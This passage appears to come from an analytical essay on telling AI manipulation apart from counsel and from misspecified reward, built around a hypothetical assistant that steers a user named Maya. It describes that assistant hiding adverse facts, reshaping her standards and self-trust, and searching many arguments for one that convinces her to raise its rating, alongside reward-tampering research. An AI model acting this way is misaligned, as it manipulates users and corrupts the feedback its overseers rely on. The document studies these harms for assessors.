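### Autonomy as endorsement

If neither Maya's earlier judgements nor her later ones automatically take priority, we need a way to tell which are really her own. Theories of autonomy try to provide one. Autonomy here means governing one's choices and values through one's own reflection.

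In 1971 Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting it. On Frankfurt's account, a person acts of her own free will when she acts on the desire she wants to act on.

Frankfurt's account works well for the resignation letter that Maya sent at eleven at night. She doesn't want to be someone who acts on that kind of impulse, so the letter didn't express her will. The account works badly for the slow change in her standards. She now wants to leave her job, and she also wants to be a person who trusts her feelings over her worries. When the assistant told her that a worry was fear talking, it was telling her which of her own motives to side with. Frankfurt identifies a person's will by the motives she sides with, so on his account Maya's new desire to leave is her own.

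As Cyr (2018) explains in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, Frankfurt's account depends only on the structure of a person's mind when she acts, and critics object that a manipulator could produce that structure. Frankfurt accepted this because he held that if a person identifies with what moves her to act, it doesn't matter how she came to do so.

Gerald Dworkin, who developed a similar theory in the 1970s, added a requirement he called procedural independence. A person's endorsement counts only if manipulation, deception and the like did not shape the reflection behind it. This leads to a plausible judgement about Maya, but only if the assessor already knows that the assistant manipulated her. Using Renzo's test to find out would again require knowing which reasons are hers.

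### How she came by the standard

In John Christman's 1991 theory, whether a desire is a person's own depends on how it developed. It is her own if she didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention to it. This holds only if nothing was inhibiting her reflection at the time and she wasn't deceiving herself.

An assessor could try something like this with Maya by giving her the transcripts, highlighting every mention of money or relief and the reply to it, and explaining how the assistant is scored. She may be appalled, or she may say she badly needed somebody to stop her worrying.

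The exercise can work even though Maya reads the transcripts after the assistant has influenced her. The assistant changed her views about money and feelings, but it may not have changed her views about whether software should set her standards by being nice to her, and she can still use those to judge the process. The exercise fails when the influence also changes the views she would use to judge it. If the assistant had taught her to trust it over herself, as Irving tried to do with Tonya, she might approve of the pattern too.

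Alfred Mele also thinks history matters, and he uses a pair of killers to show why, whom De Marco and Cyr discuss in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was young he had mixed feelings about his cruelty, and he worked to get rid of his misgivings. Sally is a gentle person until manipulators give her values like Chuck's overnight. By morning their minds may be organised in the same way, so Frankfurt's theory has trouble distinguishing them. On Mele's kind of view, they differ because the manipulators bypassed Sally's capacities to assess, endorse and sustain her own values.

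Mele's condition suits overnight brainwashing, but it would probably clear the assistant, because Maya was thinking throughout and had several evenings in which to object. Gorin's examples showed that manipulators often work through a person's reasoning. A milder version of the condition might still apply to Maya, since the assistant offered her approval where she needed a reason, which left her little to assess.

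Theories about history do have one advantage for judging software, which is that an assessor who examines how Maya's standard arose doesn't have to decide whether the assistant is more like a manipulator or a natural force. Some rival theories excuse Sally because a manipulator was behind the change. De Marco and Cyr explain that these theories run into trouble when a natural force has the same effect. If a brain fever had given Sally her new values, she would hardly seem more to blame than if a manipulator had.

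Joseph Raz describes the damage more broadly. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that manipulation leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". This fits Maya, who had the same two jobs to choose from throughout but changed how she chose between them. But we can't say that something perverted her way of deciding unless we know what a healthy way would be. A healthy way can include emotional influence. The encyclopedia points out that graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking don't seem manipulative, even when they tell smokers nothing new. Similarly, a friend's warmth might finally let Maya look at her bank balance.

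*The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) describes healthy decision-making more fully. An autonomous person can respond to considerations that really count in favour of an action, and her reasons fit her commitments and life plans. Graff gives the example of Alice, whose social media feed shows her friends at parties and then an advert for concert tickets, because the algorithm has learned that people like her click on these adverts after seeing posts of that kind. She buys two tickets to see a band she vaguely enjoys.

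An assessor can check Graff's condition about coherence by looking at how Maya judges her other decisions. If she also judges them by whether they felt right, the standard may well be hers. If she applies it only to the job, where the assistant rewarded it, she more likely picked it up from the assistant. The drawback is that the condition counts against breaking with earlier commitments, as people do when they leave a strict religion, often for excellent reasons.

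### Whether autonomy explains the wrong

These theories matter to a complaint about manipulation only if manipulation is wrong because it damages autonomy. Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that damage to autonomy has relatively little to do with why manipulation is wrong. She argued that manipulation doesn't take away the target's choice, and usually depends on the target making one. She also argued that an autonomous person wouldn't rationally refuse all manipulation, because it is pervasive in human life and often harmless or even valuable. Courtship, for example, often involves a lot of manipulation and may even require it.

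The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies to each step. People with false beliefs, or under pressure, still choose, but they are less able to achieve the ends they have set. This explains why hiding the lost customer from Maya was wrong, but not why changing her standards was wrong, because she can achieve her new ends. To cover that case, a defender of autonomy also has to consider how Maya came by her ends, as Christman and Raz do.

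The reply to Buss's second step is that a kind of manipulation isn't wrongful if an autonomous person would consent to it. This seems right. People who flirt know roughly what they are taking part in, but Maya wanted help with thinking. If someone had asked her on the first evening to let the assistant teach her to feel good about whatever she chose, she would probably have said no.

Some cases are still difficult for accounts based on autonomy. A teacher might manipulate a student into taking a class that makes her much better at critical reflection. Her autonomy grows overall, but something still seems wrong, because it would have been better to persuade her. Defenders of these accounts can answer that the teacher undermined her autonomy for a short time. But then they have to weigh a loss of autonomy now against a gain later, and a developer could claim later gains for almost any assistant.

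Sophie Gibert rejects the link more thoroughly. She argued in 2023 that manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it infringes some other right the person has against interference. *Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer, 2024) describes several of the cases she relies on. In one, a saleswoman shows a customer the expensive suits first so that the ties will seem cheap. In another, a basketball player taunts an opponent into taking risky shots. Gibert thinks both make someone's reasoning worse without wronging anyone.

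Parmer doubts this, because the ethics of sales tactics and taunting is in dispute. Players may also have accepted a convention that permits in a game what would be wrong outside it. His other objection concerns a case in which Molly, who hopes to date Tom, truthfully tells him that her friend Sue has only ever dated tall men. She does this so that Tom, who isn't tall, will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says that Molly infringes Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer replies that without a general theory of such rights, it is ad hoc to accept a right against being misled while denying a right against being manipulated.

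Gibert's view would leave Maya with a weak complaint, because the assistant didn't mislead her, she invited the conversation, and it is hard to name another right that it infringed. This seems more a reason to doubt the view than to doubt that she has a complaint.

Renzo criticised Gibert's view in a 2025 paper, *Manipulation and Practical Agency*. In his own account, the wrong lies in the manipulation itself. He argues that a manipulator uses a person's capacity to act for reasons as a means to the manipulator's own ends. This holds even if both want the same thing, because the manipulator still isn't treating the person as free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

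Other explanations of why manipulation is wrong don't rest on autonomy alone. Greenspan thinks autonomy is less central to close relationships than elsewhere, and that wrongful manipulation breaks the terms of a particular relationship. A friend who jollies Maya out of her worries may be within those terms, but an adviser who does so after she asked for help with a decision is not. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) adds an argument from welfare. Manipulation replaces a person's choice about their own life with the choice of an outsider, who probably lacks critical information. Maya's assistant, for example, knows only what she typed. This welfare objection applies whether we side with the earlier Maya or the later one.

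### What she would conclude under ideal conditions

We might also set aside both of Maya's actual judgements and ask what she would conclude if she thought under ideal conditions. Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium is a modest version of this. A person compares her judgements about particular cases with her general principles, and revises whichever seems less secure until they fit together. Maya might notice that "a good decision is one that feels right" clashes with her firm belief that her brother decided badly when he remortgaged his house to buy a boat, even though it felt right to him at the time. She could then drop the new standard without anyone telling her what to value.

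But the earlier and the later Maya would start from different judgements and might end with different ones. The choice of cases also affects what she concludes. If the assistant suggests the cases, it can bring up the aunt who stayed in a dull job for forty years and never mention the boat.

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky made a far more ambitious proposal for what a very powerful AI should aim at, which he called "coherent extrapolated volition". The AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. The same idea can be applied to one person. In Maya's case, the last condition is a problem because she used to wish to be prudent and now wishes to be guided by her feelings.

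Joe Carlsmith has argued that different ways of idealising a person may lead to different values, with no further fact about which result is correct. We could ask an idealised Maya which method is best, but we would first have to choose a method to produce her. Some of her idealised selves might also be so strange that it is unclear why the real Maya should defer to them.

*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc.* considers defining manipulation in terms of idealised reflection. An AI would be manipulating someone if it pushed her away from the conclusions she would reach with infinite time and good circumstances, and counselling her if it pushed her towards them. The essay raises doubts much like Carlsmith's, as well as the possibility that a person with literally infinite time would go mad. Another problem is that the definition depends only on where the push leads. If Maya would conclude on ideal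 reflection that she should stay in her job, terrifying her into staying would count as counselling her.

Each of these proposals also has to keep manipulation out of the reflection. An ideal Maya knows more, but someone has to give her the facts in some order and tone, and she can't use infinitely many of them at once. If we require that her sources not manipulate her, we are using the concept we are trying to define. We can partly avoid this circularity by listing good conditions without using the word "manipulation", such as Maya's free weekend with the firm's accounts. Such conditions fall far short of ideal reflection, but an assessor can check them.

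### Whether there is a line between counsel and manipulation

The essay then argues that nobody has found a principled line between changing people's goals by good counsel and changing them by manipulation. It traces our everyday distinction to intuitions about free will. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, we attribute the act to Bob's will and not to yours. But this works only if we treat a will as uncaused. Maya's desires have causes all the way back, and the better an AI can predict her, the less sense it makes to say that a decision began with her. The distinction also depends on approval, since people tend to call an influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't. This may be why self-help books promise to teach readers how to win friends and not how to manipulate people.

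The essay also criticises the more technical proposals. One is to limit an AI's overall impact on what people want, but a plain true fact can have a large impact. Another is an AI that provides information without regard to what the person ends up wanting. This resembles Gorin's and Klenk's concern with why an influencer picks a method, and it would address the case of Maya's assistant, which favoured whatever raised her rating. But a good teacher cares whether the student ends up understanding and plans the explanation around that, and what people believe affects what they want.

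These arguments give persuasive reasons to doubt that a definition could be precise enough to build into a very capable future AI, which is the essay's subject. They are a less serious problem for someone who has to judge a complaint, because a distinction can be useful without a sharp boundary, and the assessor can leave borderline cases undecided. Maya's desires have causes, but that doesn't make all the causes alike. An argument she can check and reject is different from praise she absorbs without noticing.

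The essay leaves assessors with a serious worry. If the standard is people's sense of what counts as manipulation, an AI could gradually shift the standard by shifting that sense. Assessors can partly guard against this by writing down their criteria before they look at a case and by including people who don't use the system.

### Choosing a baseline

To claim that an influence changed Maya's judgement, an assessor must choose a baseline judgement to compare hers with, and every available baseline has a drawback.

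A person's judgement from before the conversation is the easiest to use, provided that somebody recorded it, but an assessor who treats it as the correct answer rules out the possibility that she learned something. Relying on her later judgement respects her as the person who has to live with the decision and who has heard everything that was said. But an assessor who takes that judgement as final cannot detect any influence that fully worked.

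The assessor might compare Maya with how she would be if she had never opened the app. Researchers can estimate the difference for groups by comparing people who talked to an assistant with similar people who didn't, but for one person it remains a guess. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc.* reports that Max Harms proposed in 2024 to penalise an AI for any difference between a person's values and what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. This baseline doesn't distinguish counsel from manipulation, and Harms called it a stopgap because it would discourage the AI even from talking about the history of philosophy.

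Maya's friends and her mood would have swayed her even without the app, but that does little to excuse the developer. The encyclopedia describes a man called Jones on a crowded underground train, where everyone is bound to bump into somebody. He deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out of the door, so that the rival will be late for the interview. Jones did something wrong even though accidental bumping was unavoidable.

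*Constructive Alignment* suggests that the right baseline depends on context, and that in education it may be a human tutor. For Maya, it might be a competent career adviser with nothing to gain. The adviser would change Maya's mind on some points, so this baseline leaves room for learning. But it is not neutral, because someone has to choose the adviser, and even competent advisers have blind spots and follow fashions. Idealised reflection does not rely on a real adviser, but nobody can check what it would produce.

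For personal decisions, the most defensible starting point is probably Maya's own view, before she begins, of how she is willing to have her mind changed. She might welcome facts she didn't know and arguments she could repeat to her sister, but rule out flattery and any persuasion after midnight. People often make such distinctions. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that we should ordinarily trust the opinions we expect to hold in future, and a standard exception is opinions we expect to hold when drunk. Starting from Maya's earlier view lets her decide how her mind may be changed without deciding in advance what she will think.

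Her list will also leave out good influences she can't foresee, such as a novel that changes her life. Someone who grew up always deferring to others might list "tell me what to do" as an acceptable influence. The disinterested adviser is a better comparison for people like that, and for anyone who never made a list.

With this baseline, Maya's later approval counts for a lot if facts and arguments changed her mind. If the assistant's warmth changed it, the assessor should show her the transcripts and let her talk to someone with no stake in her decision before asking again. If she still prefers decisions that feel right and can explain why in terms the assistant didn't supply, the assessor should accept her judgement, but the developer should still keep her five-out-of-five rating out of the training data.

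## How chosen inputs change what a person concludes

An assessor who reads Maya's transcripts may find nothing false in them, but the assistant could still have changed her conclusion. It could have chosen which facts she heard, used what it had learned about how people respond, or changed what she noticed or what she counted as good enough. It could also have gone through hundreds of possible arguments and sent her the one she was most likely to accept.

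### Selecting true evidence

The standard model of selected evidence comes from economics. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to be right, and convicts if guilt seems at least as likely as innocence. Her prior, the belief she starts with, is that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full result honestly.

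If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If he orders a perfect test, she convicts the guilty 30%. He gets the most convictions with a test that always reports guilt for guilty defendants and reports it for innocent ones with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones test positive, and so do 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A positive result leaves the judge exactly 50% sure of guilt, so she convicts. She convicts all 60, although she knows only 30 of them are guilty. She also knows that the prosecutor picked the test to get convictions, and she makes no mistake in reasoning.

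The trick works because a negative result doesn't hurt the prosecutor, since the judge would have acquitted that defendant anyway. His only limit is that her beliefs after the test must average out to her prior. Here, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. More generally, if her prior is p and she convicts at a higher threshold t, he can get at most a fraction p/t of defendants convicted.

The judge gains nothing from this test. With it, she is right about 70 defendants in 100, because she convicts all 30 guilty ones and acquits 40 of the 70 innocent ones. She would also have been right about 70 if she had acquitted everyone.

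The same numbers could apply to Maya. Suppose she thinks the small firm has a 30% chance of lasting two years, and she will join if she thinks the chance is at least 50%. Her adviser, who wants her to join, offers to find out whether the firm hired anyone last year. He knows that all the firms that last have done so, as have three in seven of those that fail. If the answer is yes, it is true and relevant, and it raises her estimate to exactly 50%.

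Real advisers have more freedom than the prosecutor because they can withhold results. Suppose the adviser runs five such checks, and a doomed firm has an independent 3/7 chance of passing each one. He then tells Maya only about one that the firm passed. A doomed firm passes at least one of the five 94% of the time, so she should raise her estimate only from 30% to about 31%. But if she thinks he ran a single check, she will raise it to 50% and take the job.

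*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a chatbot that selects in this way and will also invent things. The user mentions a hypothesis she favours, and the chatbot reports whichever item, true or false, will most increase her belief in it. The chatbot needs no information about whether the hypothesis is true. Although the user reasons perfectly, she can become steadily more confident of something false because she doesn't know that the chatbot can be sycophantic.

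Most real questions are more complicated than whether a defendant is guilty or innocent. *Bayesian persuasion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the model to persuasive AI, and the discussion there raises a fair doubt about whether anyone could list all the relevant states of the world in most cases. The model also assumes that the prosecutor knows what the judge believes beforehand. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) drops this assumption and examines which tests a prosecutor should choose if she knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. Maya's assistant is in a similar position. It has no record of what she believed at first, but its training reflects which messages other people rated five.

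Selection is hard to spot in a transcript. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human and AI persuaders misled people with true statements alone in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. This may be because persuaders who are free to lie seldom bother to stick to true statements. But judges agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category, so they may also have missed some cases. The best evidence of selection is usually outside the transcript, such as news that the firm has lost its largest customer.

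### Learning how people choose

People take mental shortcuts that lead to predictable errors, and Deceptive Design's *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making* describes how commercial designers exploit these shortcuts. A machine can find such weak points without a list of known biases. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network on records of people playing simple games to predict their next choice. They then used trial and error to train a second system, the adversary, to steer the network's choices, because training it on people would have taken far too long. Finally, they tested the adversary on new volunteers.

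| Game | What the adversary controlled | People used to train the network | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | Which squares would win | 484 | 157 | People chose the adversary's target 70% of the time |
| Pressing a key for common shapes but not for rare ones | The order of the shapes | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 in a random order |
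| Investing money with a partner | How much the partner repaid | 232 | 209 (profit), 155 (fairness) | The adversary earned more than a random partner when it aimed for profit, and left a smaller gap in earnings when it aimed for fairness |

In the first game, people repeatedly chose the left or right square and saw a smiley face if it won. The adversary decided before each choice which squares would win, but it had to give each square exactly 25 wins. Simulations suggest that it gave wins to its target square when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's wins when the person was unlikely to choose that square and see them.

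This is also a way of selecting evidence, with the timing fitted to the individual. An auditor who counted the wins would have found that the adversary treated both squares equally. A simple count would also miss the selection if the assistant mentioned reasons to stay as often as reasons to leave, but mentioned the reasons to stay only when Maya was too tired to think about them.

In the investment game, the person received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could give any part of them to the adversary. The experimenters tripled the amount given, and the adversary chose how much to return. When the goal was profit, it repaid generously at first, cut its repayments once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. The fairness version used the same knowledge of people to make the two players' earnings more equal. Learning how someone responds, as good teachers do, is therefore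 not manipulation in itself.

The tactics depended on who was choosing. An adversary trained on a standard learning algorithm steered that algorithm to the target 73% of the time, but steered the network that imitated people only 58% of the time. The adversary trained for people also did slightly worse with real volunteers (70%) than with the network (76%). The stakes were only one cent per smiley face, and the games measured people's choices rather than their considered judgements.

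George, Iyer and colleagues argue in *Attractor Inversion* that adversaries of this kind change the pattern to which a person's choices keep returning, not just individual choices. People differed a great deal, and 36% resisted. A measure of how people tended to behave beforehand predicted their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60. The researchers propose fitting a small model to each user's activity log and flagging any drift outside the normal range. That could help an assessor decide which users to look at first, but a user who had learned something might drift too.

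### Changing attention, standards or self-trust

An influence on attention changes which parts of her information a person uses, without changing the information itself. The game with common and rare shapes is a very simple example. Nine in ten of its 350 shapes were common, and the adversary could change only the order of the shapes and could not see how the person was doing. It put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people made more mistakes, but still spread them out, probably because people who meet many rare shapes close together stay alert. Timing alone had a small effect, about two extra errors per person, after Dezfouli and colleagues excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors. *Position* (2025) likewise uses an attack based on timing to argue that security analysis of AI-assisted decisions must account for human behaviour.

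Maya knows that her savings would last four months and that she is bored at work. If the assistant asks about the boredom every evening, she may decide without thinking much about the savings. She would remember them if somebody asked, so an assessor can test for this by reminding her of the savings and seeing whether her view changes.

Changing a standard is more powerful than changing attention. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the prosecutor can't affect what the judge cares about, so he can influence her only through her beliefs. Suppose he could also persuade her to convict at a lower probability of guilt. At a threshold of 40%, he could get at most 75% of defendants convicted, up from 60%. At 30%, she would convict everyone even without a test.

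This is close to what happened to Maya in the original case. Once she took a good decision to be one that felt right, the firm's prospects mattered less, and she could decide to leave without learning anything new about the firm. An assessor can ask her how likely she thinks the firm is to last, and how likely that would have to be for her to join. If only the first answer has changed since she began, the assessor should look at the facts the assistant gave her. If only the second has changed, the assessor should look at how the assistant responded when she mentioned money or risk. Both comparisons require a record of what she thought earlier.

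The assistant could also change how much Maya trusts her own judgment. Suppose she gives the firm a 30% chance and the assistant gives it 80%. If she gives her own estimate four times the weight of the assistant's, she ends up at 40% and stays. If she later weights them equally, she ends up at 55% and leaves. The assistant has given her no new evidence about the firm, and checking its estimate would not show an assessor why she accepted it. A better sign that her trust had shifted would be that she now defers to the assistant on other subjects too, much as Tonya learned from Irving to rely on his advice.

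Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, suggests that gut feelings and explicit reasoning act as safety checks on each other. Someone whose theory justifies a monstrous act may stop because it feels wrong, and someone in a panic may pause to work out the odds. Maya's assistant weakened one of these checks by teaching her to treat her worries about money as mere fear. She could still do the sums, but she no longer saw the result as a reason to stop.

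### Searching for an argument that works

In a comment on Richard Ngo's *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky described the danger of searching for persuasive arguments. He imagined an AI that writes sentences for a person to score from 1 to 100 and aims only for a high score on the current sentence. He argued that our ability to recognise good arguments is "only rated to withstand up to a certain intensity of search". That ability evolved among people trying to persuade one another, so he expects it to fail against a system that searches much harder than a person can.

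The more false arguments an assistant searches through, the more likely it is to find one that would convince Maya. Suppose each has a 1% chance of convincing her, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 500 would convince her is then 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. If the assistant can predict which one will work, it can send only that one, and neither Maya nor the assessor will see the other 499.

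The search also makes Maya's sense of conviction nearly useless as evidence. Suppose an argument has a 20% chance of convincing her if its conclusion is true and a 1% chance if it is false. If one argument picked at random convinces her, that is fairly good evidence that its conclusion is true, because this is twenty times as likely to happen when it is. But the best of 500 arguments will almost always convince her, whether the conclusion is true or false. An assessor should therefore find out how many candidate replies the system considered and how it chose among them.

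To choose the right argument without trying them all on Maya, the assistant needs to predict well how she will respond. A preference model trained on other people's ratings can provide a rough prediction. Language models that play the listener are less reliable than they might seem. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge score how humanlike such listeners were, from 0 to 100. Ordinary language models scored about 65, real people 80, and a simulator that tracked a network of related beliefs 81. Better simulators should help researchers study persuasion safely, but they would also make this kind of search for persuasive arguments more effective.

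A more general calculation in Yudkowsky's comment treats each rating as real quality plus an error, both following a bell curve around zero. If quality and error vary equally, a sentence with a rating of 3 has an expected quality of 1.5. If the variance of the error is ten times that of quality, a sentence with a rating of 11 has an expected quality of only 1. Highly rated sentences are still better than average in both cases, so the result is disappointing but not dangerous. It becomes dangerous when people make much larger errors about some kinds of sentence than others, because a search for high ratings then tends to find the sentences that people misjudge most.

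Wei Dai had earlier made a similar claim about values. Machine-learning systems often fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool them, and in situations unlike those they were trained on. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be more robust. People may judge sensibly only within a fairly small range of familiar situations and usually judge badly outside it. An AI could take people outside this range while sincerely trying to help, for instance by offering them irresistible new pleasures or by answering a request for moral arguments with some that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai also thinks it is easier to manipulate people's values than to defend them, because a manipulator can simply check whether the target has accepted the new values, but a defender has to tell manipulation from useful discussion.

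One objection is that values can't be mistaken in the way an image classifier is when it calls a cat a dog, because there may be no fact outside Maya's values that could make them wrong. Considered judgement partly answers this, because her quick reaction to a strange new option can conflict with what she would conclude after a free weekend to think about it. The answer is weaker if the influence would still affect her conclusion after the weekend.

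Another objection is that people can reason explicitly, so they can notice a strange situation and slow down. Explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very different from those in which humans evolved. Dai accepts that explicit reasoning helps but doubts it would withstand a much stronger search, since people are good at reasoning towards what they already want to believe.

Developers could also limit the search or make its results easier to check. One commenter on Ngo's post considers the reply that developers may not need a system that searches so hard for high ratings, because many copies of a roughly human-level system could already do very useful work. But the commenter answers that a system which performs at that level and also does what its developers want may be much harder to build than one that breaks the rater. Another commenter doubts that the problem would arise if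 the system could produce only single steps of a mathematical proof and people checked each step separately. A long proof needn't have difficult steps. It is unclear how far checking single steps would help Maya, because her decision depends on considerations that nobody can check that way.

### How far vigilance protects people

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier and others argue that people are much harder to persuade than all this suggests. In their view, people compare what they hear with what they already believe, look for reasons, and keep track of who has been reliable and who has something to gain, so propaganda and advertising often achieve little. Mercier and Dan Sperber hold that reasoning developed partly to help us evaluate other people's arguments.

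Some recent evidence fits this. Moore and colleagues recorded people's beliefs after each message from a language model that was trying to change their minds. In about half of the conversations they analysed for patterns of change, the person's belief barely changed. In the others, it typically changed a lot early on and then partly reverted. Messages that relied more on authority were associated with less persuasion. However, the conversations also persuaded people about their own personal decisions. One of the statements discussed was "I should leave my current job for a less stressful role." *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) is further evidence that vigilance against false claims has limits.

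Vigilance helps Maya against selected evidence if it makes her ask what her adviser has left out. Checking his statements won't help, because they are true. Even perfect vigilance has a limited effect here. The judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing, which prevents him from making her less accurate but not from using the evidence for his own ends. She still convicts 60% of defendants, though she is right as often as she would have been without him.

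Being wary of claims gives people little protection in the game with two squares, because the adversary never claims anything. In the investment game, people did keep track of whether their partner was reliable, and the adversary used this by repaying generously in the early rounds, since people generally invested more after a good repayment. It is sensible to judge a partner by its record, but a partner that plans ahead can build a good record and then exploit it.

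Maya may also fail to notice changes in her attention and standards, because the assistant can cause them by asking questions or responding warmly, without asserting anything she would think to check. Changes in her self-trust are worse because they make her less vigilant. People usually give their own opinions extra weight, which protects Maya as long as she keeps doing it.

The objection applies most directly to the search for a convincing argument. Suppose vigilance cuts the chance that a false argument convinces Maya from 1% to 0.01%. The best of 500 arguments then convinces her only about 5% of the time, but if the chances are still independent, searching through 50,000 brings that back to 99%. The theory that people evolved to resist persuaders doesn't settle whether they can withstand such a search, because those persuaders were human. Yudkowsky's argument also relies on a balance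 between human persuaders and human listeners, and he concludes that a much stronger persuader would upset it.

Much therefore depends on whether the chances are independent. If a false argument convinces 1% of people because one person in a hundred will believe anything and the rest never accept arguments of that kind, searching through more such arguments achieves nothing. Maya is probably somewhere between these two cases. She can make herself more like the people who never give in by deciding in advance not to resign because of any argument until she has slept on it and shown it to her sister. Many of the 500 arguments would then fail for the same reason, however well the assistant had chosen among them.

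## Telling manipulation from a badly specified reward

Suppose Maya's developer finds that many people who rated their decisions five out of five had made choices they would have called reckless a month earlier. Training on a more accurate measure of what people now think of their decisions will help if the rating misreports it, but not if the rating is accurate and the assistant has changed what they think. In that case, the new measure would be just as high.

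### Misspecification, Goodhart's law and tampering

Reward misspecification occurs when the training signal fails to express what its designers or users value. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that some misspecification is inevitable, because nobody can fully translate a goal such as satisfying human preferences into a formal objective. Training then makes the problem worse through Goodhart's law, a rule from economics that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

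Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives the example of a university department that counts publications. At first the count encourages research, but after a while the staff send journals many variations of the same paper. He also works through a simple model in which we care equally about happiness, x, and beauty, y, so the value of the world is x + y. Resources are limited, so 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20. The best possible world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If the world starts with 3 of each and somebody maximises happiness alone, because beauty is hard to measure, it ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, and the total falls from 6 to 4.25. In this model, maximising a proxy always drives whatever it leaves out to the lowest possible level. A world that started with 2 of each would still end up slightly better off, so this isn't always harmful.

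Throughout the example, x + y remains the right way to value the world. Nobody persuades the population that beauty doesn't matter. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes the same assumption in a formula for a misspecified reward:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here q is how acceptable an answer really is, s is a spurious feature that people happened to reward, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the reward follows q. Suppose α is 0.7 and the spurious feature is a confident tone. A mediocre answer (q = 0.5) in a fully confident tone (s = 1) gets a reward of 0.65, while a good answer (q = 0.8) in a hesitant tone (s = 0) gets only 0.56. Better data would raise α. But an assistant that changes which answers a person finds acceptable would change q itself, which the formula does not represent.

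Research on reward tampering comes closer to Maya's case. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the reward that would encourage the intended task from the reward a system actually receives. A system can exploit a loophole in the scoring rule without changing the rule, which researchers call gaming. It can also benefit from a fault, as in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, which describes a system that prefers certain situations because a sensor error gives it the maximum reward there, although the true reward is small. A system that tampers goes further and interferes with the process that produces its reward. For example, some versions of *Super Mario* have a bug that lets a player run any code from inside the game, and a capable system might use it to set its own score.

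Everitt and colleagues divide tampering into influence on the scoring rule and influence on the information the rule receives about the world. Both can happen with Maya if we treat her as part of the scoring process. An assistant that hides the small firm's lost customer from her controls the information behind her rating. An assistant that teaches her to judge decisions by how they feel changes the rule she uses to rate outcomes. The researchers mention that social media algorithms may already be tampering. Some people suspect that these algorithms influence users' emotions to get more "likes", which would be tampering if their task is to serve useful content.

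The comparison is helpful, but the researchers loosely define both kinds of tampering as *inappropriate* influence, so it depends on what counts as inappropriate. This causes little trouble when the scoring rule is a computer program, because its designers know that the player shouldn't edit the score. It is harder to decide for Maya's judgement, since she came to the assistant partly to have that judgement improved.

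Researchers don't agree on where manipulation belongs among these faults. *AI Deception* (2025) discusses deception under reward misspecification, as sometimes the best way to exploit a flawed objective. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) treats tampering as a form of reward hacking, which it classes as a technical mechanism, but lists manipulation separately as a social one. Maier and colleagues have a category separate from misspecification, performativity, for systems that change the environment they learn from, as when a recommendation system changes what its users do. They leave it out of their main argument because they consider the research too preliminary. Some of this disagreement is only about classification, because a single case can involve both a misspecified score and a person being manipulated.

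### Finding where the gap is

An assessor can separate the two problems with three numbers. One is the score that the system received. Another is Maya's later verdict, meaning what she really thinks of her decision afterwards. The last is her informed verdict without steering, meaning what she would have thought if she had known the same facts and nobody had worked on her standards. Then

score − informed verdict = (score − later verdict) + (later verdict − informed verdict).

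The first difference on the right shows how far the score is from Maya's judgement, and the second shows how far the assistant moved that judgement. The table applies this to two versions of her assistant, with invented numbers out of ten. The developer scores one version by her later verdict and the other by the minutes she spends chatting, converted to the same scale.

| What is scored | What the assistant does | Score | Later verdict | Informed verdict without steering | Misreporting | Movement |
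|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her verdict | Steers her | 9 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Her verdict | Informs her | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Minutes of chat | Keeps her talking | 9 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Minutes of chat | Answers briefly | 4 | 7 | 7 | −3 | 0 |

Steering Maya and keeping her talking both score 9 when they should score 3. If the score counts minutes, Maya knows that the long chats did her no good, and her verdict is the same before and after them. The developer can therefore fix the problem by asking her and training on her answer instead of on minutes, which gives brief answers a 7 and long chats a 3.

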